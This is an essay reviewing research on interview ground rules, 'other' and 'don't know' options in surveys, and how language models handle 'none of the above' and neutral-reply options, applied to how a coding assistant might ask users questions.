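People who interview witnesses can start by explaining ground rules, which let the witness object. Typical ground rules tell the witness to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, to say when a question makes no sense, and to correct the interviewer's mistakes. All of the research below involves human interviewers.

The rules are most common in interviews with children, who may need permission to reject a question. Brown, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, cite experiments in which children answered questions such as "Is red heavier than yellow?" to please adults, even though they recognised them as nonsense. Politeness explains these answers much better than it explains the Moses illusion. However, when Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson reviewed research on the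 rules in *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children* (2015), only the "I don't know" rule had been studied much.

Earhart, Brubacher and colleagues (2024) tested the rules with 117 adults in *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events*. About half were aged 18 to 40 and the rest were 60 or older. Each described an important event from their life, such as a wedding, a funeral or a move. One group heard no rules, another heard three rules, and a third heard the rules and practised each one. To practise saying "I don't know", for instance, they were asked what they had eaten for lunch on a particular day years earlier.

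During the interview, the interviewer deliberately got some details wrong or used an obscure word such as "crebrity" (frequency). Participants passed if they corrected the mistake or asked what the word meant, and failed if they went along with the question. They passed 46 per cent of these tests with no rules, 57 per cent after hearing the rules and 66 per cent after practising them. Only the difference between practice and no rules was statistically significant. It was about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, although the practice group had only 34 people. Those who had practised also said "I don't know" an average of 1.15 times per interview, compared with 0.68 for people who heard no rules.

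These adults had an advantage over someone answering trivia questions because they were talking about their own lives, but those who had practised still left about a third of the problems unchallenged. Older participants corrected 70 per cent of the interviewer's mistakes but questioned only 45 per cent of the obscure words, while younger participants challenged 54 per cent of each. Earhart and colleagues suggest that knowing the event well may have led people to guess what an unfamiliar word meant. A coding assistant's users may do the same when they know their project but not the assistant's technical terms. The researchers couldn't check whether the rules made people's accounts more accurate, because nobody else had a record of the events.

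Earhart and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ali and colleagues that used a film of a staged crime, so the researchers could check the accuracy of people's accounts. Practice again helped adults reject faulty yes–no and multiple-choice questions, but not faulty questions that asked for free recall. This is encouraging for AI systems that ask multiple-choice questions. Practice didn't improve the overall accuracy of people's accounts, but the accounts were already about 90 per cent accurate and people heard only a few faulty questions.

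Children seem to benefit less. Brown and colleagues interviewed 99 children, 44 of whom had intellectual disabilities, a week after a first-aid lesson the researchers had staged at their schools. All the children learned and practised the rules, so there was no comparison group without them. In the main interview, the children said something like "I don't know" or "I can't remember" about ten times on average, but corrected the interviewer only about once. At the end, the interviewer asked 16 suggestive questions, some with false details, and the children made about five corrections on average. One child, asked what colour hat they had put on, said, "I didn't put a hat on." The children's accounts were 85 per cent accurate in the main interview, but they answered only 59 per cent of the suggestive questions correctly.

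A child's success in practice mostly did not predict whether they used a rule later, except that children who did better when practising "correct me" also made more corrections in response to the suggestive questions. Children with moderate intellectual disabilities made fewer corrections in response to these questions than any other group. Overall, a child's developmental level best predicted how accurate their account was.

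Danby and colleagues compared children who practised the rules with children who only heard them. According to Brown and colleagues, practice led children to say "I don't know" more often but didn't make them more accurate. The children rarely corrected the interviewer, with or without practice. This differs from the result with adults, though part of the difference may come from how the studies measured responses. Earhart and colleagues counted responses to planted problems, while Danby and colleagues also counted how often children used the rules unprompted, when there may have been little to correct.

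Age also affects whether children understand the rules. In *Children's performance on ground rules questions*, Dickinson, Brubacher and Poole (2015) tested 501 children aged 4 to 12 on practice questions, and few got every one right. Children found the rules against guessing and for telling the truth easiest to understand. According to Brown and colleagues, correcting an adult was harder for four- and five-year-olds, perhaps because a child first has to realise that the adult can believe something false.

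The rules can also work against each other. Palo Alto University's *Color coding, numbering, and “Wh”- questions in child interviews* summarises research in which telling young maltreated children that they could say "I don't know" reduced wrong answers but also accurate ones, including accurate corrections of the interviewer. Adding an instruction to correct the interviewer did not fix this. Children who would otherwise have objected may have found it easier to say "I don't know". If adults behave similarly with AI systems, adding a "don't know" button to an assistant could lead users to correct fewer false premises.

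Dickinson and colleagues put the usual time for instruction in the ground rules at two to four minutes, and the Dutch police manual requires officers to practise the rules with child witnesses, according to *Practicing ground rules in police interviews with child witnesses*. Dutch officers also explain that a repeated question doesn't mean the first answer was wrong. An AI system might usefully say the same, since a user who rejects a question and then sees it again could conclude that the objection was mistaken. However, *Ground Rules in Forensic Interviews* cautions that more intensive practice can harm other aspects of children's testimony.

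### Permission to object and noticing the mistake

To reject a false premise, a person has to notice it and then be willing and able to say so. Ground rules and opt-out options mainly help with saying so. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave their participants about as much permission as possible, but they still rejected fewer than half of the faulty questions. For a premise as easy to miss as the one in the Moses question, an "Other" or "doesn't apply" option would probably fail more often than it worked.

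Practice with ground rules has a similar limit. To practise "correct me", the interviewer in Brown and colleagues' study might call a five-year-old boy a three-year-old girl. The mistake is so obvious that the exercise teaches the boy how to object but does little to teach him to spot subtler mistakes. Practice may still help with noticing, because someone who has just corrected an interviewer may listen more carefully for the next error. Earhart and colleagues' results could reflect greater willingness to object, closer attention, or both.

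It is hard to say how often a coding assistant's user would notice the false premise about passwords. The user knows their own plans better than most people know trivia. But nobody has told them to expect faulty questions, and they may not have thought about where passwords go until the assistant asked.

Changing the question may help people notice a false premise more than adding another option does. Erickson and Mattson also asked people whether a statement beginning "Moses took two animals" was true or false. People answered mistakenly 27 per cent of the time, about half the rate for the original questions. Erickson and Mattson moved Moses to the front and changed the task at the same time, so either change could explain the improvement.

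An assistant could apply the same idea by asking "Will the app store passwords?" before it asks where to store them. The user then has to think about passwords instead of databases, and can correct the assistant by answering "no". This adds a question, which is probably worthwhile when a lot of later work depends on the premise, as it does with a password table. But the assistant can only ask about an assumption if it recognises that it is making one.

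## Does an "other" option or an open question undo the effect of a list?

A list of answers can steer people even when the question's premise is sound. Suppose a coding assistant asks whether it should write documentation, tidy the code or add a dark mode next. The project could use all three, but the user's most urgent problem is a failing test, which isn't on the list. The designer could add an "Other" field, or drop the list and ask an open question. Survey researchers have tried both with human interviewers, and people's answers still depended heavily on how the interviewer asked.

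### Four problems that people rarely name

Schuman and Scott (1987) ran the best-known experiment on this, published in *Science* as *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*. Interviewers asked one group of Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They asked a second group the same question with a list of four problems: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. Schuman and Scott picked these four because people rarely named them. At the end of the question, interviewers told the second group that they could name a different problem if they preferred.

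About 2 per cent of the first group named one of the four problems, while 60 per cent of the second group chose one. If the invitation had made the closed question work like an open one, nearly everybody in the second group would have named something else, but at most 40 per cent did. Many people evidently understood the invitation, since a large minority used it. It was also more explicit than the "Other" option in most software, because the interviewer said in a full sentence that another answer was welcome.

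The list reminded people of four problems, but the invitation to name "a different problem" didn't remind them of unemployment or crime. To use the invitation, people had to think of a problem themselves and judge it more important than the four they had just heard. Some probably satisficed, meaning they gave the easiest acceptable answer instead of working out the accurate one. Others may have sincerely decided, once somebody mentioned schools, that schools mattered most.

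The experiment shows how much a badly chosen list can change people's answers, but most lists are better chosen. If the four problems had been ones that people usually name, the two groups would probably have differed much less. An assistant usually lists the answers that suit most projects, so a typical user may lose little. But much like Schuman and Scott's second group, a user with unusual needs gets a list of other people's priorities and an invitation to name their own.

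People who answer surveys often form an opinion on the spot, which makes them easy to influence. A user who has already settled on SQLite will probably type it under "Other" when the assistant offers only Postgres and MongoDB. The same user may have no settled view about what the assistant should do next, and could readily choose documentation even though a test is still failing. The survey result probably applies better to questions on which the user has no settled view, though Schuman and Scott tested neither kind.

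### Open questions steer people too

Schuman and Scott's second experiment makes it harder to treat the open answers as what people really thought and the list as what distorted them. They asked about the most important national or world events and changes of roughly the previous half-century. Under 2 per cent of people named the invention of the computer when they answered in their own words, but about 30 per cent chose it from a list.

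These people had surely heard of computers. Many may not have thought of them, because "events" brings wars and assassinations to mind more readily than inventions. Others may have thought of computers but assumed that the interviewer wanted something more like a war. Either way, many people left out an answer they were willing to give, so the open question also framed their responses. The open version would have shown very little about how much importance people gave the computer.

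A question about children gave a similar result. According to *Other Problems with Polls*, a page of an online psychology textbook, Schuman and Presser asked what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on the list, 61.5 per cent chose it, but 4.6 per cent mentioned it when people had to come up with their own answer. Some who didn't mention it may have taken the idea for granted, or had it in mind without finding the words for it.

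The wording of an open question can also determine which issues people consider. For decades, pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country today, and few people in recent years have said global warming or the environment. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) instead asked about the most serious problem facing the world in the future if nobody does anything to stop it, and found more concern about both. Both questions were open, but the older one was only about the United States today. In the same way, a user would probably mention missing backups if asked "What could go wrong with this project next year?" but not if asked "What should I fix today?"

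Open questions also make people work out what counts as an answer. Fricker and Dashen (2001), in *How Do People Interpret Open-Ended Categorical Questions?*, found that people misread category names in systematic ways. They most often included things wrongly when they took a category to cover anything that served a particular goal. For example, a user asked which databases a project uses might mention a spreadsheet because it also stores the project's data. A list of databases would make the intended meaning clearer. Fricker and Dashen recommend adding instructions to such questions, and an assistant could do this without listing any answers.

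Open answers can still show what matters to people. The political scientist John Geer tested two common doubts about them. One was that they measure how articulate people are, but *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988) found that almost everyone in American election surveys answered such questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer. The other was that people mention whatever happens to occur to them, but his experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991) showed that, on balance, open answers reflect people's important concerns. This is good evidence that what people mention matters to them, but weaker evidence about what they leave out, which can be a lot, as in the computer example.

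Answers to open and closed questions also agree more often than the *Science* paper might suggest. In an online survey, Reja, Manfreda and colleagues (2003) asked some people an open question about the most important problem facing the internet and others a closed one. Both versions ranked the problems in much the same order. Rankings can agree while the percentages differ, so a list may reliably show which answers are popular but mislead about how popular they are. An assistant, though, usually has only one user to ask and needs that person's answer to be right. A list can steer that user away from a failing test even if it would barely change the ranking across hundreds of people.

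Reading a question on a screen may also differ from hearing an interviewer read it aloud. Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, note that people who can see the questions may be less affected by their order. A user who sees "Other" next to the listed options doesn't have to remember it, but nothing on the screen reminds them of the answers the assistant left out.

### What children say after choosing "something else"

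To use an "other" option, people have to reject the listed answers and then produce a better one. London, Hall and Lytle separated these steps in a study of 94 children aged three to five, *Does It Help, Hurt, or Something Else?* (2017). Interviewers of child witnesses in the United States commonly add "or something else" to multiple-choice questions because they rarely know whether the right answer is among the options.

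A research assistant spent about 20 minutes with each child and touched them on harmless places such as the elbow. About a week later, an interviewer asked the child 30 questions. Ten were questions with a correct option, such as whether the child had played with a doll or a monkey. Ten had no correct option, such as whether the research assistant had tickled or arm-wrestled them. The child couldn't know the answers to the other ten, such as whether the research assistant's father was a firefighter or a doctor. Half the children heard only two options. The other half also heard "or something else", always at the end, and if they chose it, the interviewer asked a follow-up such as "What did you play with?"

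| Question | Correct with two options | Correct with "something else" added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer listed | 61% | 54% |
| No correct answer listed | 15% | 31% |
| Child couldn't know | 23% | 30% |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. "Something else" doubled the rate of correct answers when the list didn't include the correct one, which is when interviewers hope it will help. But the children still got more than two thirds of those questions wrong or said they didn't know. Even the five-year-olds, who did best, were correct only about half the time.

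When neither of two listed options was correct, children still picked one 69 per cent of the time. Adding "something else" as an option reduced this to 39 per cent, but correct answers rose by only about half as much. Most of the remaining difference came from wrong answers in the children's own words, which rose from 3 to 11 per cent of replies. "Don't know" replies also rose slightly.

In some of these mistakes, children made up an answer. They had used a doll with no name, and when the interviewer asked whether it was called Sally, Sammy or something else, one child said "Uncle Frank." Another chose "something else" when asked about the interviewer's favourite fruit and then said "Carrots." When children answered in their own words on questions they couldn't know the answer to, only 29 per cent of those given the extra option said that they didn't know. Choosing "something else" implies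 that the child has another answer in mind, and the interviewer then asks what it is.

The children may not always have chosen the option for a good reason. They picked it 35 per cent of the time, about what random choice among three options would produce. They weren't simply guessing, because they answered in their own words more often when no listed answer was correct (41 per cent) than when one was (26 per cent), but they could have used the option much more selectively.

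Part of the trouble was memory, since children got only a little over half of the questions right even when the correct answer was listed. London and colleagues also describe an experiment by Stolzenberg, McWilliams and Lyon that required no memory. Children aged three to six looked at toy figures and said how their clothing was placed. They did almost equally well with and without "something else", although in that study nobody asked them what the something else was.

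Adults would do better than these children, but two of the problems could still arise with AI systems. One is that an answer in someone's own words looks more trustworthy than a choice from a list. London and colleagues warn that courts consider details more reliable when a child produces them, even though the option "something else" can prompt a child to invent them. An assistant might give too much weight to a hasty reply under "Other" for the same reason.

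The other problem is that an "other" option doesn't correct a question's false premise. London and colleagues give the example of an interviewer who asks a child exactly how someone touched them when nobody did. The child could sensibly say "something else", since neither of the options offered is true, but the interviewer would then ask where the touching happened, and the child would have to object to a second question with the same false premise. A user who doesn't need a database would be in the same position if an assistant responded to "Other" by suggesting more databases.

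### AI models and "none of the above"

Many AI models also pick a listed answer to a multiple-choice question when none is right. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on a large set of exam questions. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with "none of the above", accuracy fell by 30 to 50 per cent. DeepSeek-V3, for example, dropped from 90.8 to 65.7 per cent. Scores stayed close to normal when "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer, so its presence alone didn't cause the drop. In an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average scores also fell, from 61 to 42 per cent, when "none of the above" was correct.

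The models lost less accuracy in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate a mathematical answer first and then find that it isn't on the list. In business ethics, it has to compare the options, and one of them will usually look best. For the same reason, a person who decides what they want before reading an assistant's menu may be less influenced by it.

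The researchers also trained one small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions of this kind. Its accuracy rose from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent when "none of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1 to 54.7 per cent when that was a wrong option. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the model choosing "none of the above" more often, whether or not it was right.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four newer models on problems about matching people or goods according to ranked preferences. One task was to pair people up so that no two would rather have each other than their assigned partners. When people rank some partners equally, a strict version of this task may have no solution. The models had to choose from a short list of proposed matchings, sometimes with "none of the above" added. No model chose "none of the above"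 when a listed matching was valid, but all four chose it too rarely when no listed matching was valid.

A different opt-out option produced the opposite mistake. When the models had to construct a matching and could reply that none existed, they caught more of the impossible cases but also gave up on many solvable ones. In a separate task about what a person's stated preferences imply, the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it even when there was enough information. Both models now have successors, whose error rates may differ. The results still give reason not to judge an opt-out option only by how often answerers use it.

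### Does a list remind people, or tell them what is acceptable?

A list can remind people of answers they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, and it can suggest which answers the asker finds acceptable. Lau (2014), in *Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons*, expects both effects in surveys that ask why people did something. For example, an interviewer who reads out an embarrassing reason may give it tacit approval.

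Survey researchers call one form of the second explanation "question constraint", the idea that people assume they have to choose from the answers provided. Schwarz (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, objects that this explanation is incomplete. Before people report an answer, they have to understand the question, recall relevant information and form a judgment, and a list could influence each of these steps.

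Schuman and Scott's first experiment counts against the simplest version of question constraint, which is that people choose from a list only because they think they have to. The interviewer told people outright that they could name another problem, and most still chose from the list. The invitation may well have led some people to look beyond the list, but measuring how many would require a third group that heard the four problems without the invitation.

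A subtler version of the same explanation is still possible. Even when invited to give another answer, people may take the four problems as a sign of what the interviewer has in mind and want to give a relevant reply. The computer example fits this version and the reminder explanation equally well. Including an invention in the list shows people that inventions count as events, but it also reminds people of computers if they weren't thinking of them.

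The children's results suggest that permission has some effect of its own. "Something else" named no new answer, so it couldn't remind a child of what had really happened, yet children chose far fewer wrong answers from the list when it was offered. Some of them had presumably been choosing from the list because they thought they had to. Permission didn't help them remember the right answer, though. It may also matter more to children than to adult users, because children want to please adults.

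The evidence from adults suggests that a list affects answers mainly by reminding people of options, and partly by implying which answers are acceptable. This conclusion is tentative because the open and closed questions in these experiments differed in both respects. Researchers could separate the two effects fairly easily. They could mention computers to one group in an unrelated question earlier in the survey, which would remind people of computers without suggesting that a computer was an acceptable answer. They could tell a second group that inventions count as events, without giving examples. If the first group named the computer much more often than the second, reminders would be the better explanation.

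The same experiment would be useful with an AI assistant, because the two explanations call for different remedies. If users treat a list as a rule, the assistant can say that its options are only examples and that any job in the project counts. If users choose what the list brings to mind, neither that sentence nor a field labelled "Other" will help much, and the assistant would have to find out what users think before showing them any options.

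In *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys* (2008), Schuman argues that open and closed questions both constrain answers, and that combining them can produce closed questions that are manageable and likely to be valid. He notes that researchers often recommend this combination but seldom use it. He also recommends asking people why they chose a listed answer. Asking everyone is usually too expensive in a poll, so he describes putting the question to people at random. An AI system can ask every user at almost no cost, but some will invent a reason for a choice they hardly thought about.

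For a single user, the assistant could first ask "What should I work on next?" and show its three suggestions only after the user replies. Someone worried about the failing test would probably mention it straight away, and the list could still remind them of the documentation. If the assistant showed the list first, the user would already have been thinking about dark mode when they answered in their own words.

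## Who uses a "don't know" or "doesn't apply" option?

A user who rejects every answer on an assistant's list may have nothing to type under "Other" either. Designers can give such users a "don't know", "no opinion" or "doesn't apply" option. Choosing it is easy because it takes one click and no typing, but the asker learns very little about why someone chose it.

If the assistant adds a "Don't know" option to its question about whether to store passwords in Postgres or MongoDB, at least six kinds of user might pick it, and each needs something different from the assistant.

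| Why the user picks "don't know" | What the assistant should do next |
|---|---|
| They have no preference | Choose a database |
| They don't know enough to judge | Explain the difference or recommend one |
| They can't tell which passwords the question means | Reword the question |
| People will log in with Google, so neither answer fits | Stop planning for passwords |
| They know but would rather not say | Carry on without the answer |
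| They are in a hurry | Ask later, or choose something easy to change |

"Doesn't apply" is more specific than "don't know" and would mostly attract the fourth user. But most of the research is about "don't know" and "no opinion" options in surveys by human researchers. They have argued mainly about two kinds of people, those who have no opinion and those who have one but don't want to make the effort to work it out.

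### Opinions about laws that hardly anyone knows

Survey interviewers have traditionally accepted "don't know" as an answer without offering it. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, warn that this practice may push people into giving opinions they don't have. They describe experiments by Schuman and Presser, who asked Americans about two proposed laws that few people, if any, would have heard of. When the interviewer didn't mention "no opinion", 30 per cent gave an opinion, compared with 10 per cent or fewer when it was one of the choices.

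Other researchers got similar results with an issue they had made up. A question about an invented law rests on the false premise that the law exists. Offering "no opinion" removes most of the invented opinions because it lets people avoid judging the law, but someone who picks it may still believe the law is real.

In a stronger version, called a full filter, researchers first ask "Do you have an opinion on this?" and put the main question only to people who say yes. According to Kalton and Schuman, full filters typically raised the share of "don't know" replies by 20 to 25 percentage points compared with the standard question. The increase was much smaller for one very familiar topic and much larger for an unfamiliar one, as you would expect if the filter mostly removes people who know little about the topic.

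*Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) reports experiments with three invented issues. It concludes that people offer opinions on such issues largely because of pressure to answer, which comes from how interviewers word the questions and handle "don't know" answers.

Ignorance may not be the whole explanation. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policies that didn't exist, and that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so. The results suggest that people guess what an unfamiliar name refers to and give their view of that. A programmer who prides themselves on knowing databases might answer an assistant's question about a setting that doesn't exist, while a beginner would choose "don't know".

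### Does the option invite people to stop thinking?

Offering a "don't know" option on a fictitious issue loses no real opinions, but on real issues, some of the people who choose it might otherwise have given a meaningful answer. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) examined this possibility with nine experiments from three household surveys.

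Krosnick and colleagues found that the option appealed most to people with the least education, people who answered in secret instead of aloud, and people who put little effort into the survey. People also chose it more often on later questions. The researchers then checked whether offering the option improved the remaining answers. If it screened out people who were inventing opinions, the remaining opinions should have been more consistent over time. But answers were no less consistent without the option, and they responded just as sensibly to deliberate changes in a question. The researchers concluded that the option may not improve the data and may lose some meaningful opinions.

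Some of this evidence may have explanations other than satisficing. People with less education may pick "no opinion" because they know less about the issues, and people answering in secret may find it easier to admit ignorance. The effect of a question's position is more convincing, because people are more likely to get tired during a survey than to forget their opinions. The consistency result is the most important, since the option's supporters would have expected the opposite.

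The position effect suggests that users who answer "don't know" at the start of a task may really not know, but by an AI assistant's fifteenth question they more likely want the questions to stop. Asking fewer questions would then probably help more than removing the "don't know" option.

### Both sides are partly right

Krosnick and colleagues used face-to-face and telephone interviews conducted around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the option again online, where no interviewer is waiting for an answer. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Only half saw a "don't know" option below these two answers, but everyone could skip a question.

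When people could only skip, they did so 10 times out of 19,240, or 0.05 per cent of the time. When "don't know" was also on the screen, 15 per cent of replies were "don't know" or a skip. Letting people skip was therefore almost useless for finding out who had no opinion. Some of the menus and forms described earlier let users leave a question unanswered but don't offer "don't know", and their designers might mistake a lack of blanks for a sign that everyone had an answer. However, the people in this study were members of a paid survey panel, who may feel more obliged to complete every question than a coding assistant's users do.

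The share of people who chose "don't know" varied widely by policy. It was 38.5 per cent for the estate tax, which the American government charges on large inheritances, and 20 per cent for cuts to the capital gains tax. For the other six policies, which included abortion and the minimum wage, it was between about 6 and 13 per cent. The option also had a larger effect on people who knew less about politics, raising non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among those who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right, compared with about 10 points among those who got four or five right.

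Both sides can explain these patterns, because a person who knows little about taxes has less of an opinion to report and would also have to work harder to form one. Elkjær and Wlezien looked at how sure people were of the answers they gave. People who had the option and didn't use it were more confident, by 0.6 standard deviations on the estate tax but only 0.07 on the minimum wage. This fits the idea that unsure people had chosen the option instead of answering. It doesn't quite prove that they had no opinion, since people with weak opinions may also be the quickest to satisfice.

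Among people who took a side, the option changed the overall balance between support and opposition by about one point on average, which was not statistically significant. It had a larger effect among people who knew little about politics. This group split almost evenly on keeping the estate tax when the option was missing, but when it was offered, only 39 per cent of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that some people without an opinion had been answering at random, which pushes any result towards 50–50. On three of the eight policies, however, this group's answers didn't move in the direction they had predicted.

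They conclude that people mostly use the option to satisfice on familiar issues, and mostly to report having no opinion on obscure ones. A coding assistant could apply this by offering "don't know" when it asks how the database should handle two simultaneous edits. A user who has never thought about that will otherwise pick an answer more or less at random, and the assistant will treat it as a requirement. A question about the colour of a button probably doesn't need the option, because anyone can form a view on the spot.

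When a survey respondent says "don't know", the pollster loses one answer, but an AI assistant given the same reply usually has to decide for the user. Saying "don't know" to an assistant can therefore be a good way to delegate, if the question was sound.

### Does "don't know" hide knowledge?

Researchers can test this more directly with factual questions, because they can check the answers. Some political scientists have argued that cautious people say "don't know" even when they know the answer or could make a good guess, and that surveys offering the option therefore underestimate what the public knows.

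Most of the evidence suggests that people who choose "don't know" are not hiding knowledge. Luskin and Bullock ran a randomised experiment in American surveys with live interviewers in 2011 and found no sign of hidden knowledge. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the test online in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study and Google Surveys, and got the same result in both. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, asked people who had chosen "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were no better than chance.

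Brown and Pope did find hidden knowledge on a third platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money. They attribute this to the workers' experience with attention checks and other quality controls, which teach them to avoid errors. This explanation is plausible and fits the trivia experiments described earlier, in which people who could lose money for a wrong answer said "don't know" slightly more often. If it is right, whether "don't know" conceals knowledge depends partly on what happens to people who make mistakes. A user who once spent an afternoon undoing the assistant's work after a careless choice might become equally cautious.

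People may also choose "don't know" to hide opinions they expect others to disapprove of. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by Berinsky in which a "don't know" option let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration. People who do this are the fifth type of user in the table, and we can't tell them apart from people who have never thought about the issue by counting "don't know" replies.

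Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people saying "don't know" explained about half the variation between questions in how confident the other respondents were. So if many users choose "don't know" when an assistant asks about simultaneous edits, the company should probably also trust the other users' answers less. An assistant with only one user can't calculate this share.

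### Asking people why they opted out

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran, shows another way to reduce the ambiguity. It asked professional philosophers which of several standard positions they accepted or leaned towards on questions such as free will and the existence of God. It offered separate replies for those who rejected these positions, including "the question is too unclear to answer", "there is no fact of the matter" and "accept an alternative view", rather than a single "other". Philosophers could also say they were undecided.

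One question was about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. The listed answers were that the person survives and that the person dies. A philosopher who firmly believes there is nothing left to discover beyond the facts about bodies and memories would choose "no fact of the matter". One who wants to know what "survives" means before answering would choose "too unclear", but might answer a clearer question. One who is still weighing the arguments would say they were undecided, and might settle on an answer after more reading. A single "other" option would have combined all three, and readers might have mistaken the total for a measure of indecision.

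The same reply can also mean different things on different questions. "Undecided" on whether God exists is close to agnosticism, which many people hold as a considered position. "No fact of the matter" would be a much stranger answer to that question than to the one about the teletransporter. The survey listed three positions on free will, and someone with an unusual theory could choose "an alternative view" to reject only the listed positions while accepting that the question has an answer.

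These distinctions match the three things a question fixes. People who choose "an alternative view" reject the listed answers, those who choose "no fact of the matter" reject the premise that one answer is correct, and those who choose "too unclear" ask for a rewording. For the password question, the equivalents might be "another database", "the app won't store passwords" and "I don't understand the question".

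Philosophers are unusually good at telling these objections apart and unusually willing to make them. Other people may find a long row of opt-out options confusing, or pick whichever comes first. But naming the objections could help people notice them. "Don't know" doesn't identify a fault in the question. "The app won't store passwords" reminds the user of that possibility, much as a list reminds people of answers they hadn't thought of. "This question doesn't apply to my project" is less precise, but it covers assumptions the assistant doesn't know it has made.

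### When an AI interviewer asks again

An asker can also accept a plain "don't know" and follow it up. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) tested an AI interviewer that used a language model, speech recognition and a synthetic voice to survey 104 people from an American survey panel by telephone. When someone said "don't know" to one question, the system gently asked once more for their best attempt at an answer.

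They list this among the system's strengths, and there is a reasonable case for it. If Krosnick and colleagues are right, some people who say "don't know" have an opinion and need only a little encouragement to work it out. A follow-up also gives someone who misheard the question a second chance to answer. Old automated telephone systems couldn't respond sensibly to a "don't know", and one extra request takes a few seconds.

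The case against asking again after a "don't know" is that people who meant it find their answer hasn't been accepted. Bishop and colleagues identified this kind of pressure as a source of opinions on invented issues. On factual questions, the best guesses that Sturgis, Allum and Smith collected suggest that the second reply may be worthless, and the AI interviewer could record it as an ordinary answer.

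Late in their survey, Elkjær and Wlezien repeated some of the questions, removing the "don't know" option for people who had been offered it the first time. One person complained that they had not learned anything about the estate tax in the space of a few pages, and that their second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid". This person could have skipped the question but evidently didn't feel able to.

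Leybzon and colleagues' study can't settle the matter, because it measured whether people completed the survey and how they rated it. Also, only 30 people finished the main survey. The researchers acknowledge that an interviewer that is too strict about acceptable answers may frustrate people until they hang up, while one that accepts anything may collect poor data.

Another change they made is easier to defend, because it clarified an answer the person had already given, whereas someone who says "don't know" may have no answer to clarify. In the first round of calls, if the choices included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" and a person just said "liberal", the system sometimes chose "somewhat liberal" for them. In the second round, it asked which they meant instead of guessing.

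An assistant could avoid much of the pressure by asking for the reason instead of another answer. After "don't know" to the password question, it might say, "Would you like me to choose, or is something wrong with the question?" A user who doesn't care can let the assistant choose, and a user with Google login can say so. If the assistant presses for a best guess, it should at least record that the user first said "don't know" and choose a design that is easy to change.

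### Models that may answer "equal" or "depends"

Researchers who study AI models' values also have to decide whether to offer an opt-out option, in this case to the AI. They often ask a model to choose between two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and use many such choices to rank its stated preferences. They then give it detailed dilemmas in which two values conflict and it has to act on one of them, and use those choices to rank its revealed preferences. The two rankings often disagree.

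In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) suspected that part of the disagreement came from forcing models to choose. They tested 24 language models on 16 values and, in some versions, let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When comparing values in the abstract, the models gave one of these neutral replies between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, so they had picked a side in the forced version only because it offered no alternative.

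The researchers left neutral replies out of the rankings and measured how closely the stated and revealed rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). The match generally improved when models could reply neutrally about their stated preferences but not in the dilemmas. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so the preferences it still stated when it could reply neutrally were a much better guide to its behaviour in the dilemmas.

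When models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas, the match fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models gave so many neutral replies that few choices remained, and a ranking built from a handful of choices is unreliable, so the drop doesn't show that their preferences had reversed. The option improved the measurement when it removed weak answers but made it unreliable when it removed nearly all answers.

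A neutral reply may mean that a model has no settled preference, or that training has taught it to avoid taking sides, and the two would look the same in the data. Mahajan and colleagues mostly read neutral replies the first way. This may be right for some models, since whether truthfulness outweighs privacy depends on the case. But training could also explain why some small models chose one neutral reply most of the time. Gemma 3 4B said "Equal Preference" in about 70 per cent of cases, and Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "Depends". People do something similar in surveys. Kalton and Schuman report experiments in which adding a middle position raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 49 percentage points.

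"Depends" is at least easier to follow up than "equal" or "don't know", because the asker can reply "On what?" If the model names a relevant condition, such as whether someone's life is at risk, its answer is more useful than either of the two options offered. If it can't name one, it probably chose "depends" out of habit.

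## What changes when the answerer can ask what a question means or rephrase it?

A user who can't tell which passwords an assistant means would do better to ask than to pick "don't know." Survey researchers have long disagreed about how human interviewers should respond when someone asks what a question means, and some train their interviewers not to explain anything.

### The rule against explaining

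Suppose an interviewer asks someone whether they had more than one job last week, and the person asks whether babysitting for several families counts as one job or more. Under strictly standardised interviewing, the interviewer can't tell them. They may only repeat the question or the possible answers, or say something neutral such as "Whatever it means to you." Supporters of this rule worry that interviewers who explain will nudge people towards particular answers, and they want everyone to hear exactly the same words.

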